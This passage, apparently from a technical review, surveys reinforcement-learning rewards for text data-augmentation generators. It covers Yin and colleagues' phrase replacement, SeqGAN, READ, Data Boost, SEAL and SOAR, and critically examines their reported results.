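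### Replacing one phrase at a time

Whether an edit works depends on the sentence around it. *GenAug* (Feng, Gangal and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from a restaurant review whose writer "got sick from the food". Replacing keywords with dictionary synonyms turned "bread pudding" into "scratch pud". Adapting the text to a new topic produced a version in which the writer got sick from the coffee and "the food was good". A fixed list of synonyms can't prevent such errors, but a policy that takes the context as input might.

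Yin, Shang and colleagues (2019) trained such a policy in *Dialog State Tracking with Reinforced Data Augmentation*. The learner is a dialogue state tracker, which records what a user has asked for so far, for example food = Italian, price = cheap, area = don't care. The generator takes a sentence and a phrase $p$ in it, and chooses a replacement for $p$ from a given set $C_p$.

Yin and colleagues took replacements for ordinary phrases of one to three words from a public paraphrase database. For phrases that name what the user wants, they used the other possible values and changed the label to match, so a request for Italian food could become a request for Cuban food with the label food = Cuban. They had first tried a neural paraphrasing model, but almost none of its sentences helped.

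This is a contextual bandit, a reinforcement-learning problem with a single step. The generator receives a context, takes one action and gets a reward, and nothing it does affects the next context. The state $s$ combines the tracker's internal representation of the phrase with the word vector of the candidate, its difference from the vector of the original phrase, and the element-wise product of the two vectors. A small network turns this into a score $f$ between 0 and 1, and dividing by the sum of the scores gives the policy:

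$$\pi(p' \mid s) = \frac{f(s, p')}{\sum_{\tilde{p} \in C_p} f(s, \tilde{p})}.$$

The original phrase is one of the candidates, so the generator can also leave the sentence alone.

The reward has two parts. For the first, the generator takes a bag of 25 sentences and edits it $M$ times, which yields $M$ different versions. The tracker trains on each version, starting from the same parameters, and $U_j$ is its accuracy on validation data after training on version $j$. Every replacement in that version then receives the bag-level reward

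$$R^B_j = \frac{2\,(U_j - \min_k U_k)}{\max_k U_k - \min_k U_k} - 1,$$

which runs from −1 for the worst version to +1 for the best. Yin and colleagues set $M = 2$. With only two versions, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether their accuracies differ by a tenth of a point or by twenty points. The reward is therefore a comparison and not a measure of improvement, and the better version earns +1 even if both made the tracker worse.

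The second part of the reward distinguishes the sentences within a bag by whether the tracker predicts each new sentence's label correctly before training on it. A wrong prediction, like low affinity, can mean either that the sentence is hard and informative or that the replacement has spoiled the label. Yin and colleagues use the result for the whole bag to decide between the two. If the bag reward is at least zero, the instance-level reward is $c$ for a wrongly predicted sentence and $c/2$ for a correctly predicted one. If the bag reward is negative, the values are $-c$ and $-c/2$. With their setting of $c = 0.5$, the two parts add up as follows.

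| | Tracker wrong on the new sentence | Tracker right |
|---|---|---|
| Better version of the bag | +1.5 | +1.25 |
| Worse version of the bag | −1.5 | −1.25 |

The generator and the tracker take turns training over five rounds. In each round, the generator starts from a new random policy and learns from 200 bags, which takes 400 short training runs of the tracker. It then edits the whole training set, leaving out any replacement that it rates the least probable of the candidates, and the tracker trains on the original and edited sentences together. The improved tracker supplies the rewards for the next round. Restarting the policy each round lets it adapt to what the current tracker has yet to learn.

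The table shows joint goal accuracy, which counts a dialogue turn as correct only if every recorded value is right. WoZ contains dialogues about restaurants. MultiWoZ covers several topics, but the results are only for its restaurant part.

| Share of training data | WoZ, tracker alone | WoZ, with edits | MultiWoZ, tracker alone | MultiWoZ, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
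| 20% | 72.5 | 81.5 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| 50% | 81.7 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 85.2 |
| 100% | 88.3 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |

Choosing at random from the same candidates lowered accuracy on the full data to 88.0 on WoZ and 82.7 on MultiWoZ, so the candidates by themselves were slightly harmful and the gain came from how the policy chose among them. In a question about restaurants that are not overpriced, the trained policy gave its highest probability to replacing "overpriced" with "too expensive" and its lowest to "cheap enough", which would have reversed the request. Removing the bag-level reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on WoZ and 2.4 on MultiWoZ, and removing the instance-level reward lowered it by 0.9 and 1.3.

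The large gains with little data deserve some caution because Yin and colleagues describe shrinking only the training set. The generator's rewards may still have been calculated on a full-sized validation set, which someone with so few labelled dialogues would probably not have.

### Rewarding text for looking real

Replacing phrases keeps most of the original sentence, which limits how much an edit can add. A generator that writes whole sentences avoids this limit, but it needs a reward that doesn't depend on comparison with an original. The first widely used reward of this kind came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adapted this method to text by using the discriminator's output as the reward for REINFORCE.

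A discriminator can only judge finished sentences, while the generator chooses one token at a time. SeqGAN estimates the value of each choice by finishing the sentence in several ways. With $Y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a sentence of length $T$, and $D$ for the discriminator's probability that a sentence is real, the value of adding token $y_t$ is

$$Q(Y_{1:t-1},\, y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big) \quad \text{for } t < T,$$

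where the $N$ sentences $Y^{(n)}$ all begin with $Y_{1:t}$ and the generator samples the rest. For the last token, the value is simply $D(Y_{1:T})$. Suppose the generator has written "I expected to" and adds "hate". If three completions get probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the value of "hate" is 0.6. This gives every token its own reward, at the price of $19N$ extra completions for each sentence of 20 tokens.

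The generator first learns from real text in the ordinary way. Training then alternates between the generator and the discriminator, which retrains on real sentences and the generator's latest output. When Lantao Yu and colleagues gave the generator many updates for each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading.

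To measure quality exactly, the SeqGAN paper used a randomly initialised network as the source of "real" sequences and computed how improbable the generator's output was under that network. Ordinary training scored 9.04 (lower is better), a policy gradient with a word-overlap reward 8.95, and SeqGAN 8.74. This measure does not penalise repetition, so a generator that produced one highly probable sequence over and over would get an excellent score. In a test with Chinese poems, 70 experts judged 20 poems from each source. They took 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of the poems generated after ordinary training and 60% of the real ones.

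SeqGAN generates text without labels, and nobody trained a classifier on that text in these experiments. The same is true of Self Data Augmentation, which Ping Yu and colleagues built on SeqGAN's reward five years later. Its generator learns from its own best sentences. A buffer keeps the sentences that score highest on a chosen metric, and the discriminator alternates between telling new output from the training data and telling it from the buffer. Training starts with six rounds with the training data for every round with the buffer, and the ratio gradually falls to one to one.

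On image captions, the full method raised a strong recurrent generator's score from 0.404 to 0.599 on BLEU-5, which measures overlap with reference text in sequences of up to five words. The discriminator reward without the buffer reached only 0.416. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words, reached 0.526 with no reinforcement learning. On longer sentences from news text, BLEU-5 was 0.280 for the generator alone, 0.289 with the reward but no buffer, 0.312 with EDA and 0.330 with the full method. BLEU-2 gains were larger with less training text, at 4.1% with a twentieth of the news data and 1.6% with all of it.

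Part of the gain in BLEU follows directly from the method, because the buffer chose its sentences by their BLEU-3 overlap with training text. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the original generator 2.97, the full method 3.11 and real sentences 4.10. Using the discriminator reward without the buffer lowered the score to 2.67, so rewarding realism had made the text less convincing to people.

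Sharma, Kumar and Kumar (2025), in *READ*, connect a generator of this kind to a classifier. They have a few labelled sentences and many unlabelled ones. The classifier, built on the pretrained model BERT, has $k$ outputs for the real categories and one more for "fake". It learns to put labelled sentences into their categories, to keep all real sentences out of the fake category, and to put generated ones into it. A separate network computes the generator's reward and takes as one of its inputs the classifier's probability $p_{k+1}$ that a sentence is fake:

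$$R(x) = \sum_t r_\phi(s_t, a_t, p_{k+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ the next word. The reward network learns to score real text highly, and since real text has a low $p_{k+1}$, the generator earns more when it fools the classifier.

READ labels generated text "fake", so the text never needs a correct task label. One listed output changes "How is the element strontium purified?" into "How long is the element strontium purified?" The task is to sort questions by the type of answer required, so copying the old label to the new question would have added an error. The generated text helps indirectly, because the classifier has to learn what real questions have in common in order to reject it.

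With 108 labelled questions, READ improved accuracy on a six-category question task by 68% over ordinary fine-tuning and by 26% over GAN-BERT, a similar method whose generator produces internal feature vectors instead of text. With 85 labelled sentences in a five-level sentiment task, the gains were 14% and 9%. These gains are probably relative, and they shrank on both tasks as the number of labels increased. When Sharma and colleagues removed the fake probability from the reward, accuracy fell in every setting, so the link to the classifier helped. They did not compare READ with simple edits such as EDA or back-translation.

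### Steering GPT-2 toward a class

SeqGAN and READ train small generators from scratch. *Data Boost* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from GPT-2, which could already write readable English but could not write a positive or ironic tweet on demand. The method steers GPT-2 during generation without changing its weights.

The target is a list of words typical of the class. For a word $x$ and a class $c$, the salience score is the geometric mean of two fractions,

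$$S_{x,c} = \sqrt{\frac{n(x, c)}{\sum_k n(x, c_k)} \cdot \frac{n(x, c)}{\sum_{x'} n(x', c)}},$$

where $n(x, c)$ is the number of times the word occurs in examples of the class. The first fraction is high for words that occur mainly in this class, and the second for words that are common within it. The 500 or 1,000 words with the highest scores form the list $W_c$.

Suppose the positive film reviews contain 10,000 words, and "delightful" occurs 18 times in them and twice in the negative reviews. Its score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.0018} \approx 0.04$. "Film", with 150 occurrences on each side, scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.015} \approx 0.087$. A common word with no sentiment can therefore outrank a positive one, so the list includes words related to the topic of the data as well as words that indicate the class.

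At each position, GPT-2 computes a probability distribution $p_t$ over the next token. The salience gain compares this distribution with the vectors $e_w$ of the listed words,

$$G_t = \sum_{w \in W_c} \log\,(p_t \cdot e_w),$$

and the reward for the token is

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{c}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\, G_t\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{c}),$$

where $\pi$ is the original GPT-2 and $\pi_c$ the steered version. The ratio has the same role as in PPO: the tokens $a_t$ come from the original model, and the ratio corrects for the difference.

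The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the steered model close to the original, but the divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It is averaged over the original model's choices, so the penalty grows when the steered model gives low probability to words that GPT-2 would have used. To keep the divergence near a target $\sigma$, the weight $\beta$ doubles when the divergence reaches $2\sigma$ and halves when the divergence drops to $\sigma/2$.

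Data Boost raises the reward by taking several gradient steps on GPT-2's hidden states, the stored activations that summarise the text so far. It then samples a token from the changed distribution and moves to the next position. Generating a 30-token text this way takes less than a second. The method is only loosely reinforcement learning, because the reward is differentiable and the method follows its gradient directly. It also discards its adjustments after each text, so the generator does not improve from one text to the next.

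The experiments classified tweets by type of normal or offensive content (four classes), sentiment (three levels), and irony. According to the abstract, Data Boost raised F1 by 8.7% on average with 10% of the data. The learning curves for offence and sentiment don't include results at 10%, but they show gains of similar size. With 1% of the data, F1 rose from 38.9 to 51.3 for offence and from 20.5 to 29.6 for sentiment. For irony, the smallest dataset, it rose from 50.3 to 59.1 with 10%. In these runs, generated tweets brought the training set up to 80% of the size of the full dataset, so with 1% of the data, 79 of every 80 training examples were synthetic.

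Generated tweets were less useful for training than real ones. When Ruibo Liu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced a quarter of it with generated text, F1 fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Replacing three quarters lowered it by 6.0 to 6.8 points. For sentiment, a BERT classifier scored 51.4 with only 20% of the data, 61.4 when generated tweets made up the rest, and 67.9 when real ones did. The generated tweets therefore gave about 60% of the improvement that real tweets did.

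The next table compares Data Boost with six earlier methods, all using the same BERT classifier. The generated text added to the training data equals 30% of the dataset in the 10% columns and 40% in the 40% columns. The first row shows results without added text, taken from other experiments in the paper.

| Added text | Offence 10% | Offence 40% | Sentiment 10% | Sentiment 40% | Irony 10% | Irony 40% |
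|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 | – | 58.2 | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Typing and spelling errors | 67.0 | 66.1 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 53.2 |
| Dictionary synonyms and antonyms | 67.5 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| EDA | 63.7 | 62.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| Words with similar vectors | 67.3 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 58.5 |
| Replacements from a language model | 66.3 | 71.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 51.8 | 59.3 |
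| Back-translation through French | 65.5 | 72.4 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Data Boost | 69.5 | 78.4 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 59.1 | 63.9 |

Data Boost has the best score in five of the six tests. The exception is sentiment with 10% of the data, where back-translation and language-model replacements beat it. But the comparison overstates its advantage. With 40% of the data, all six other methods did worse on offence and irony than adding no text, and several scored lower than they did with 10%. Four times as much real data should not make a classifier worse, so these baselines were probably badly tuned or very noisy.

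Liu and colleagues also asked 178 people to rate tweets for readability and for agreement with the assigned label. Agreement was higher for Data Boost than for unsteered GPT-2 in eight of nine classes, and the difference was significant in five. In seven classes, agreement did not differ significantly between Data Boost and real tweets. Data Boost's tweets were rated about as readable as real tweets, or more readable. Unsteered GPT-2 got the highest readability scores in the hateful and abusive classes, which suggests that steering can reduce readability. Participants knew each sample's source and label before they answered, so the ratings were not blind.

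The method works best for classes with a characteristic vocabulary. For metaphor, sarcasm and formality, F1 rose by only 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7 points, even when just 1% of the original data was available. The film reviews would have the same problem. A reward for typical positive words makes GPT-2 more likely to write "delightful" and less likely to write "not bad at all", but the learner's mistakes are on sentences with phrases like "not bad at all".

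### What realism and correct labels leave out

Realistic, correctly labelled text can still fail to improve the learner. The rewards in SeqGAN, Self Data Augmentation and Data Boost would be the same whether or not the learner could already handle negation. Liu and colleagues measured how much their generated tweets helped, but only afterwards, and they didn't use the result to train the generator. READ's reward uses the classifier's output, but only its prediction of whether a text is fake. Of the systems described so far in this section, only Yin and colleagues' phrase replacement trains the learner on the new text and rewards the generator according to the result.

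The gains were also measured with older models. The generators were small recurrent networks or GPT-2, and the learners were at most the size of BERT or XLNet. Data Boost improved XLNet, the best classifier on two of its three tasks, by only 1.0 to 3.7 points, while a Transformer without pretraining gained 2.1 to 13.1. Current language models can write a labelled review on request, without a discriminator or a list of typical words. The designs are still of interest, but the results are little evidence of what the same rewards would achieve with current models.

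Newer systems use reinforcement learning, or a close relative, to adjust a model that already writes well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty but needs no separate reward model. In *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a paraphrasing model. From five paraphrases of each sentence, they marked the one whose sentence vector was farthest from the original's as preferred and the nearest as rejected. They report an average gain of 10.52% over 12 datasets, more than three points ahead of the next best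 method. The preference rewards only distance from the original, so preserving the label depends on the paraphraser's general tendency to preserve meaning.

Liu, Tian and Song (2025), in *Balanced Training Data Augmentation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, pair preferred and rejected rewrites of a sentence based on whether they keep its label and how similar their topic is to the original's. The task is to find the sentiment toward one named thing in a sentence, such as a laptop's battery life. The preferred rewrite keeps the label, according to a classifier not yet trained on the task, and has the lowest topic similarity to the original. The rejected one fails the label check and has the highest similarity. When every rewrite keeps the label, however, they prefer the most similar one instead.

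The same conflict arises when the text is for pretraining and has no labels. *RePro* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that rewrites web pages. It rewards the model for raising a page's automatic quality score and, separately, for keeping the page's meaning, structure and length. Like the two DPO methods, it computes its rewards without training a learner on the text.

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) casts doubt on how much novelty matters for classifiers. The study compared 11 augmentation methods, none of which used reinforcement learning, on seven datasets, with 5,000 training examples and five runs each. On the balanced datasets, nearly all the methods scored within about one point of each other. On a task with 28 emotions, some of them very rare, macro F1 was 18.2 without augmentation, 27.7 with EDA and 25.7 with the best method that prompts a language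 model.

The best method, which scored 29.2, only adds copies of existing training sentences. It takes the vector of an example, moves it part of the way toward another example of the same class, and retrieves the nearest real training sentence of that class. Some of its advantage over no augmentation probably comes from longer training, because doubling the data with a fixed number of passes also doubles the number of updates. But the texts generated by language models added the same number of updates and helped less. Inoshita found that these texts often differed in length from the real examples and clustered away from them.

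The language model in these tests was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. Replacing it with a Qwen3 model of the same size raised the score of the most elaborate generation method from 22.9 to 28.1, close to the result for copying. For six of the rarest emotions, including grief and relief, there were almost no examples to copy. Copying and word-level edits scored zero on these emotions in every run, while two of the methods that generate text occasionally reached an F1 between 7 and 33.

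## Rewarding the generator for the learner's measured improvement

In Yin and colleagues' phrase-replacement system, a small dialogue tracker trained on each edited bag, and its accuracy afterwards determined the generator's reward. The same kind of reward can train a language model that writes whole texts. A copy of the learner trains on the text, and its test score is the reward. When the measure is accuracy on a set of test questions, Thrush and colleagues' objective is to maximise the learner's expected accuracy after it has trained on the generated text. This objective has no term for realism, correct labels or difficulty, so any text counts as good if the learner does better after training on it.

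### SEAL: from a passage to training text

Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to get new facts into a model's weights. The facts came from SQuAD, a public collection of encyclopaedia passages with questions and answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B with 7 billion parameters, was both generator and learner. With an invented passage about a lighthouse, one evaluation goes like this:

1. The model receives the passage and a prompt to list its implications. The passage states that the lighthouse opened in 1874 and had keepers until 1971.
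2. The model writes a list, one implication per line, such as "Keepers worked at the lighthouse for 97 years."
3. Each line becomes a short training document. A copy of the model trains on these documents for ten passes with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.
4. The updated copy answers about five questions on the passage, without the passage in its prompt. GPT-4.1 marks the answers.
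5. The share of correct answers is the score of the list, and the copy goes back to its old weights.

(The released code also adds the passage itself to the training text, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out.)

The generator wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and each list's score was its average over three separate fine-tuning runs. Zweiger and colleagues kept the best list for each passage and trained the generator on these 50 lists. They chose this method, called filtered fine-tuning, because PPO and GRPO were unstable in their tests. Two rounds took 1,500 fine-tuning runs, at 30 to 45 seconds per evaluation, and gave the generator only 100 lists to learn from. The reward is a comparison, like the one between Yin and colleagues' two versions of a bag, because the best of five lists is kept even if all five are poor.

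The next table shows the percentage of correct answers to 974 questions about 200 new passages. In the first column, the learner trains on one passage at a time and starts afresh for each one. In the second, it trains on text from all 200 passages together, with five generated lists per passage.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
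| Passage and lists from the untrained generator | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and lists from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, while restating its content in several ways helped a lot. Reinforcement learning then added 7.3 points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200, perhaps because five lists from the untrained generator already cover much of what one good list would.

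Zweiger and colleagues stress that SEAL's text beat text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With one passage, the 0.7-point margin is about seven questions out of 974, which is well within sampling error. The 4.4-point margin with 200 passages is more convincing, particularly since the generator had trained only for the single-passage task.

### Asking for a longer list

In the example that Zweiger and colleagues show, the lists became longer and more detailed over the two rounds, so the researchers checked whether a different prompt could achieve the same thing without reinforcement learning. All scores are for one passage at a time.

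| Prompt asks for | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt gained 9.6 points, which is more than the gain from two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt. Asking for rewrites worked equally well. So trying a few prompts could have produced a good part of SEAL's headline improvement without reinforcement learning.

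Reinforcement learning still helped on top of the better prompts. It added 6.2 points to the rewrites and 7.1 to the very long lists, so it did more than make the output longer. The paper's text gives the gain as roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but for the long list it was only 2.5. The results also weaken the comparison with GPT-4.1, which received only the original prompt and might have done much better if it had also been asked for a long list or for rewrites.

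### Choosing training settings for puzzles

The second SEAL experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Here the generator chose settings for training a learner on altered copies of the example grids, instead of writing training text. It made four yes-or-no choices about kinds of alteration (such as rotating or resizing the grids) and chose which tokens to train on, the learning rate and the number of passes.

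The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, produced 15 forms for each of 11 training puzzles. The generator then trained on the forms that led to a correct solution within 375 training steps. On 8 new puzzles with 5 forms each, 72.5% of the forms led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles when it had only the examples in its prompt.

These percentages come from 40 attempts, so successes rose from 8 to 29. Zweiger and colleagues selected the puzzles in advance to be solvable with good settings, and one fixed, human-designed setting solved all eight puzzles. The generator could therefore succeed by learning a single good setting and repeating it. The experiment shows that training with this reward can find workable training settings, but it provides little evidence about writing text or about ARC as a whole.

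### Forgetting after repeated updates

SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the current passage, so it does not penalize updates that damage older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues tested for this damage by updating one model on eight passages in sequence without resetting it. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

A longer sequence gave a much worse result. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran SEAL's procedure on 100 passages in a row. Afterwards, the model answered 1.3% of the questions on earlier passages, while a model with no updates answered 28.2%. Even immediately after each update, accuracy on the new passage averaged only 13.7%. The settings may have been unfavourable, because training on all 100 passages together in the same experiments scored 26.5%, slightly below the model with no updates. Joint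 training on 200 passages had raised SEAL's accuracy by 11 points.

Wang and colleagues put forgetting into the reward. After passage $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \text{Acc}_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1} \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \left(b_s - \text{Acc}_s\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_s$ is the current accuracy on the questions for passage $s$, and $b_s$ was the accuracy right after the model learned that passage. If the model gets 60% on the new passage and has lost 20 points on average on the old ones, the reward with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.4.

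Their model uses this reward to learn which of its layers to update, on training text fixed in advance. The forgetting penalty raised final accuracy on earlier passages from 14.6% to 20.5%. Always updating the last ten layers, with no learned choice, gave a similar 20.1%, but accuracy right after each update was 28.8% instead of 35.4%. All of these final scores are below the 28.2% that the model scored without any updates. It is still unknown whether a forgetting penalty would teach a generator to write less damaging text.

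### SOAR: easier problems on the way to hard ones

SEAL's learner could answer a third of the questions before training. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied the same kind of reward to problems that the learner almost never solves. They took mathematics problems from three collections (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench), sampled 128 answers to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and kept only those that the model never answered correctly. They used half of these problems for training and half for testing.

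Ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on such problems because it needs correct answers to reinforce. But a model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule, and practicing on these could help it solve the difficult problem. Sundaram and colleagues' system, SOAR, trains a generator to write such exercises. The generator and the learner start as copies of the same model.

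In each step of the outer loop, the generator writes 256 problems with answers. Its prompt is always the same and lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry. The hard problems never appear in it. A program divides the output into four sets of 64. In the inner loop, a copy of the learner practises on one set for ten steps of reinforcement learning, with the generator's answers as the answer key, and then attempts 64 real problems from the hard training half. The reward for set $X_k$ is the change in accuracy on these problems $Q$,

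$$R(X_k) = \text{Acc}_Q(\theta'_k) - \text{Acc}_Q(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the learner before practice and $\theta'_k$ the learner after it. To reduce noise, SOAR averages this over four separate practice runs, and all 64 problems in the set receive the same reward.

The update uses RLOO, a version of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each sample is the mean reward of the other samples. If the rewards for the four sets are 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, their advantages are about +0.020, +0.007, −0.007 and −0.020. The generator becomes more likely to write problems like those in the first two sets.

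Normally SOAR makes no further use of the practised copies. But when the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, it promotes a learner that practised on the best set, making that learner the new starting point, and saves the problems in the set. The threshold is low, since a gain of 0.01 on 64 problems is about two thirds of a problem. Runs lasted up to 200 outer steps, and none had more than four promotions. The saved collections contained between 128 and 256 problems.

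Finally, a fresh copy of the original model trains on the saved problems and the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard, plus generated with a difficulty reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
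| Hard, plus SOAR's saved problems | 18.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Hard, plus 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

Training on SOAR's problems roughly doubled the score on MATH compared with training on hard problems alone. Sampling four times as many answers per hard problem gave a score of only 12.4, so the additional computation does not explain the gain. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP, so the learner still fails on nearly every attempt.

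OlympiadBench was not used to compute the rewards. The score of 12.0 comes from problems that SOAR saved while training on HARP, and those it saved while training on MATH gave 10.6. On MATH and OlympiadBench, 128 ordinary problems from the MATH training set worked better than any that SOAR generated. The method is therefore mainly of interest when no collection of easier problems is available.

The difficulty reward in the third row needs no real problems. The learner answers each generated question 32 times, and the reward is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of answers that match the generator's own, except that the reward is 0 if none match. Of three generators trained this way, one produced problems that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. SOAR trained four generators for each of MATH and HARP, and their results were much more consistent. The difference in average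 performance is less certain. On MATH, the two methods' averages were 4.8 points apart, but the standard deviations across runs were 7.5 points for the difficulty reward and 5.3 for SOAR.

The saved problems are also a somewhat selective sample, because they came from two runs per collection, each with several promotions. Sampling 128 new problems from each of the four trained generators avoided this selection and gave similar scores of 19.1 on MATH and 11.2 on HARP.

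Problems from the untrained generator also helped, so it is harder to tell how much the generator's training added. Sundaram and colleagues compare the learning curves for the two. On MATH and HARP, the trained generator's results stayed near the top of the untrained generator's range, and on OlympiadBench the two overlapped more. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model write good problem sets more often, though it could already write some by luck. The trained generator solved no more of the hard test problems than the original model, so training did not make it better at mathematics.

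Small changes to the procedure also mattered. When the generator wrote the question and answer in two separate steps, there was never more than one promotion, and the MATH score did not exceed 11.4. When early tests included sample questions in the prompt, the generator often just copied them.

### Useful problems with wrong answers

SOAR does not check the generated answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each problem was well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether its answer was correct. They also measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set.

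| Source of problems | Well-posed | Correct answer | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Difficulty reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR's trained generators | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| SOAR's saved problems | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

Training on the saved problems helped, even though two thirds of them had no correct answer. In one example from Sundaram and colleagues, the task is to find the value of $x$ in $f(x) = (x^2+1)/(x-1)$, but the problem gives no value for $f(x)$. The answer supplied with it is 2.

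The difficulty reward produced the most correct answers, as expected, since a question gets no reward unless some of the learner's answers agree with the generator's, and they are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a particular wrong one. But its questions were less useful than SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck learner, a question's structure and coherence matter more than whether its answer is correct.

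That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The problems with the most correct answers were also by far the least varied, and Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety made them less useful. Isolating the effect of correctness would require correcting the answers to SOAR's problems and training on them again, an experiment they do not report. The results do show that a set with mostly wrong answers can be useful.

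This may also be specific to how SOAR's learner trains. The learner writes its own solutions, so a wrong answer key mostly leaves good solutions unrewarded. SEAL's learner trains directly on the generated sentences, so it would learn a false implication as fact.

### The test set and the learner behind the reward

Rewarding a generator for measured improvement requires a task on which to measure the learner. SEAL needs questions with reference answers for every passage it trains on, and SOAR needs hard problems with known answers, 359 for MATH and 714 for HARP. These are needed only during the generator's training, so SEAL's trained generator can write implications for a new passage that has no questions. For collections of text without any questions, Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is in its prompt, though the reward would then depend on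 the quality of those questions.

Rewards from small tests are noisy, and choosing the highest score favours texts that scored well by chance. With five questions per passage, one more correct answer raises the score of a fine-tuning run by 20 points. Suppose five lists are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring list will then appear, on average, about 12 points better than it is. SEAL's published scores don't have this bias, since they come from new passages, but some of the 100 winning lists probably won by chance.

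Over many rounds, a generator can also learn the peculiarities of the test that rewards it. To catch this, the owner in the film review example could use 100 of the 200 held-back reviews for the rewards and keep the other 100 for a final check. SEAL and SOAR both separate their reward and final tests in this way. But SEAL uses the same kind of short factual question in both, so SOAR's gains on OlympiadBench are better evidence that the benefit extends beyond the test used for training.

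Training that improves accuracy on one kind of task can also reduce it on others. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) applied SEAL to every query in a mixed stream of tasks. Accuracy on questions about passages rose from 4% to 47%, but fell from 53% to 16% in mathematics and from 25% to 1% in programming. The average across all eight kinds of task was slightly lower than without any updates.

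The reward is also specific to a learner. In an example run of SOAR on HARP, the reward dropped after each promotion because the improved learner gained less from the problems that had helped its predecessor. If a problem's value changes this much within one model, it could easily differ between models. Neither SEAL nor SOAR tested this, as every learner was a copy of the model that the generator started from. *Ask to Distill* (2026) deliberately ties its reward for writing questions to one particular student and the teacher whose outputs it learns from, and scores each question without training the student on it. Relying on a single learner's reward is a risk for a dataset meant for general use, and averaging the improvement over several different learners would multiply the computation needed.

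SOAR gives every problem in a set the same reward, so the generator becomes more likely to produce the meaningless questions in a good set along with the useful ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplemented SOAR and found only two to four different reward values among the 256 problems in each step. In that comparison, computing a separate reward for each problem from the learner's gradients led to higher final accuracy than SOAR, although the SOAR result came from a single run of 20 steps.

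## Estimating what one example teaches without a full training run

SOAR trains four copies of the learner to get a single reward for 64 problems. Gradients can provide a separate reward for each text with much less computation, because they indicate how training on the text would change the learner before that training happens.

### Influence through one gradient step

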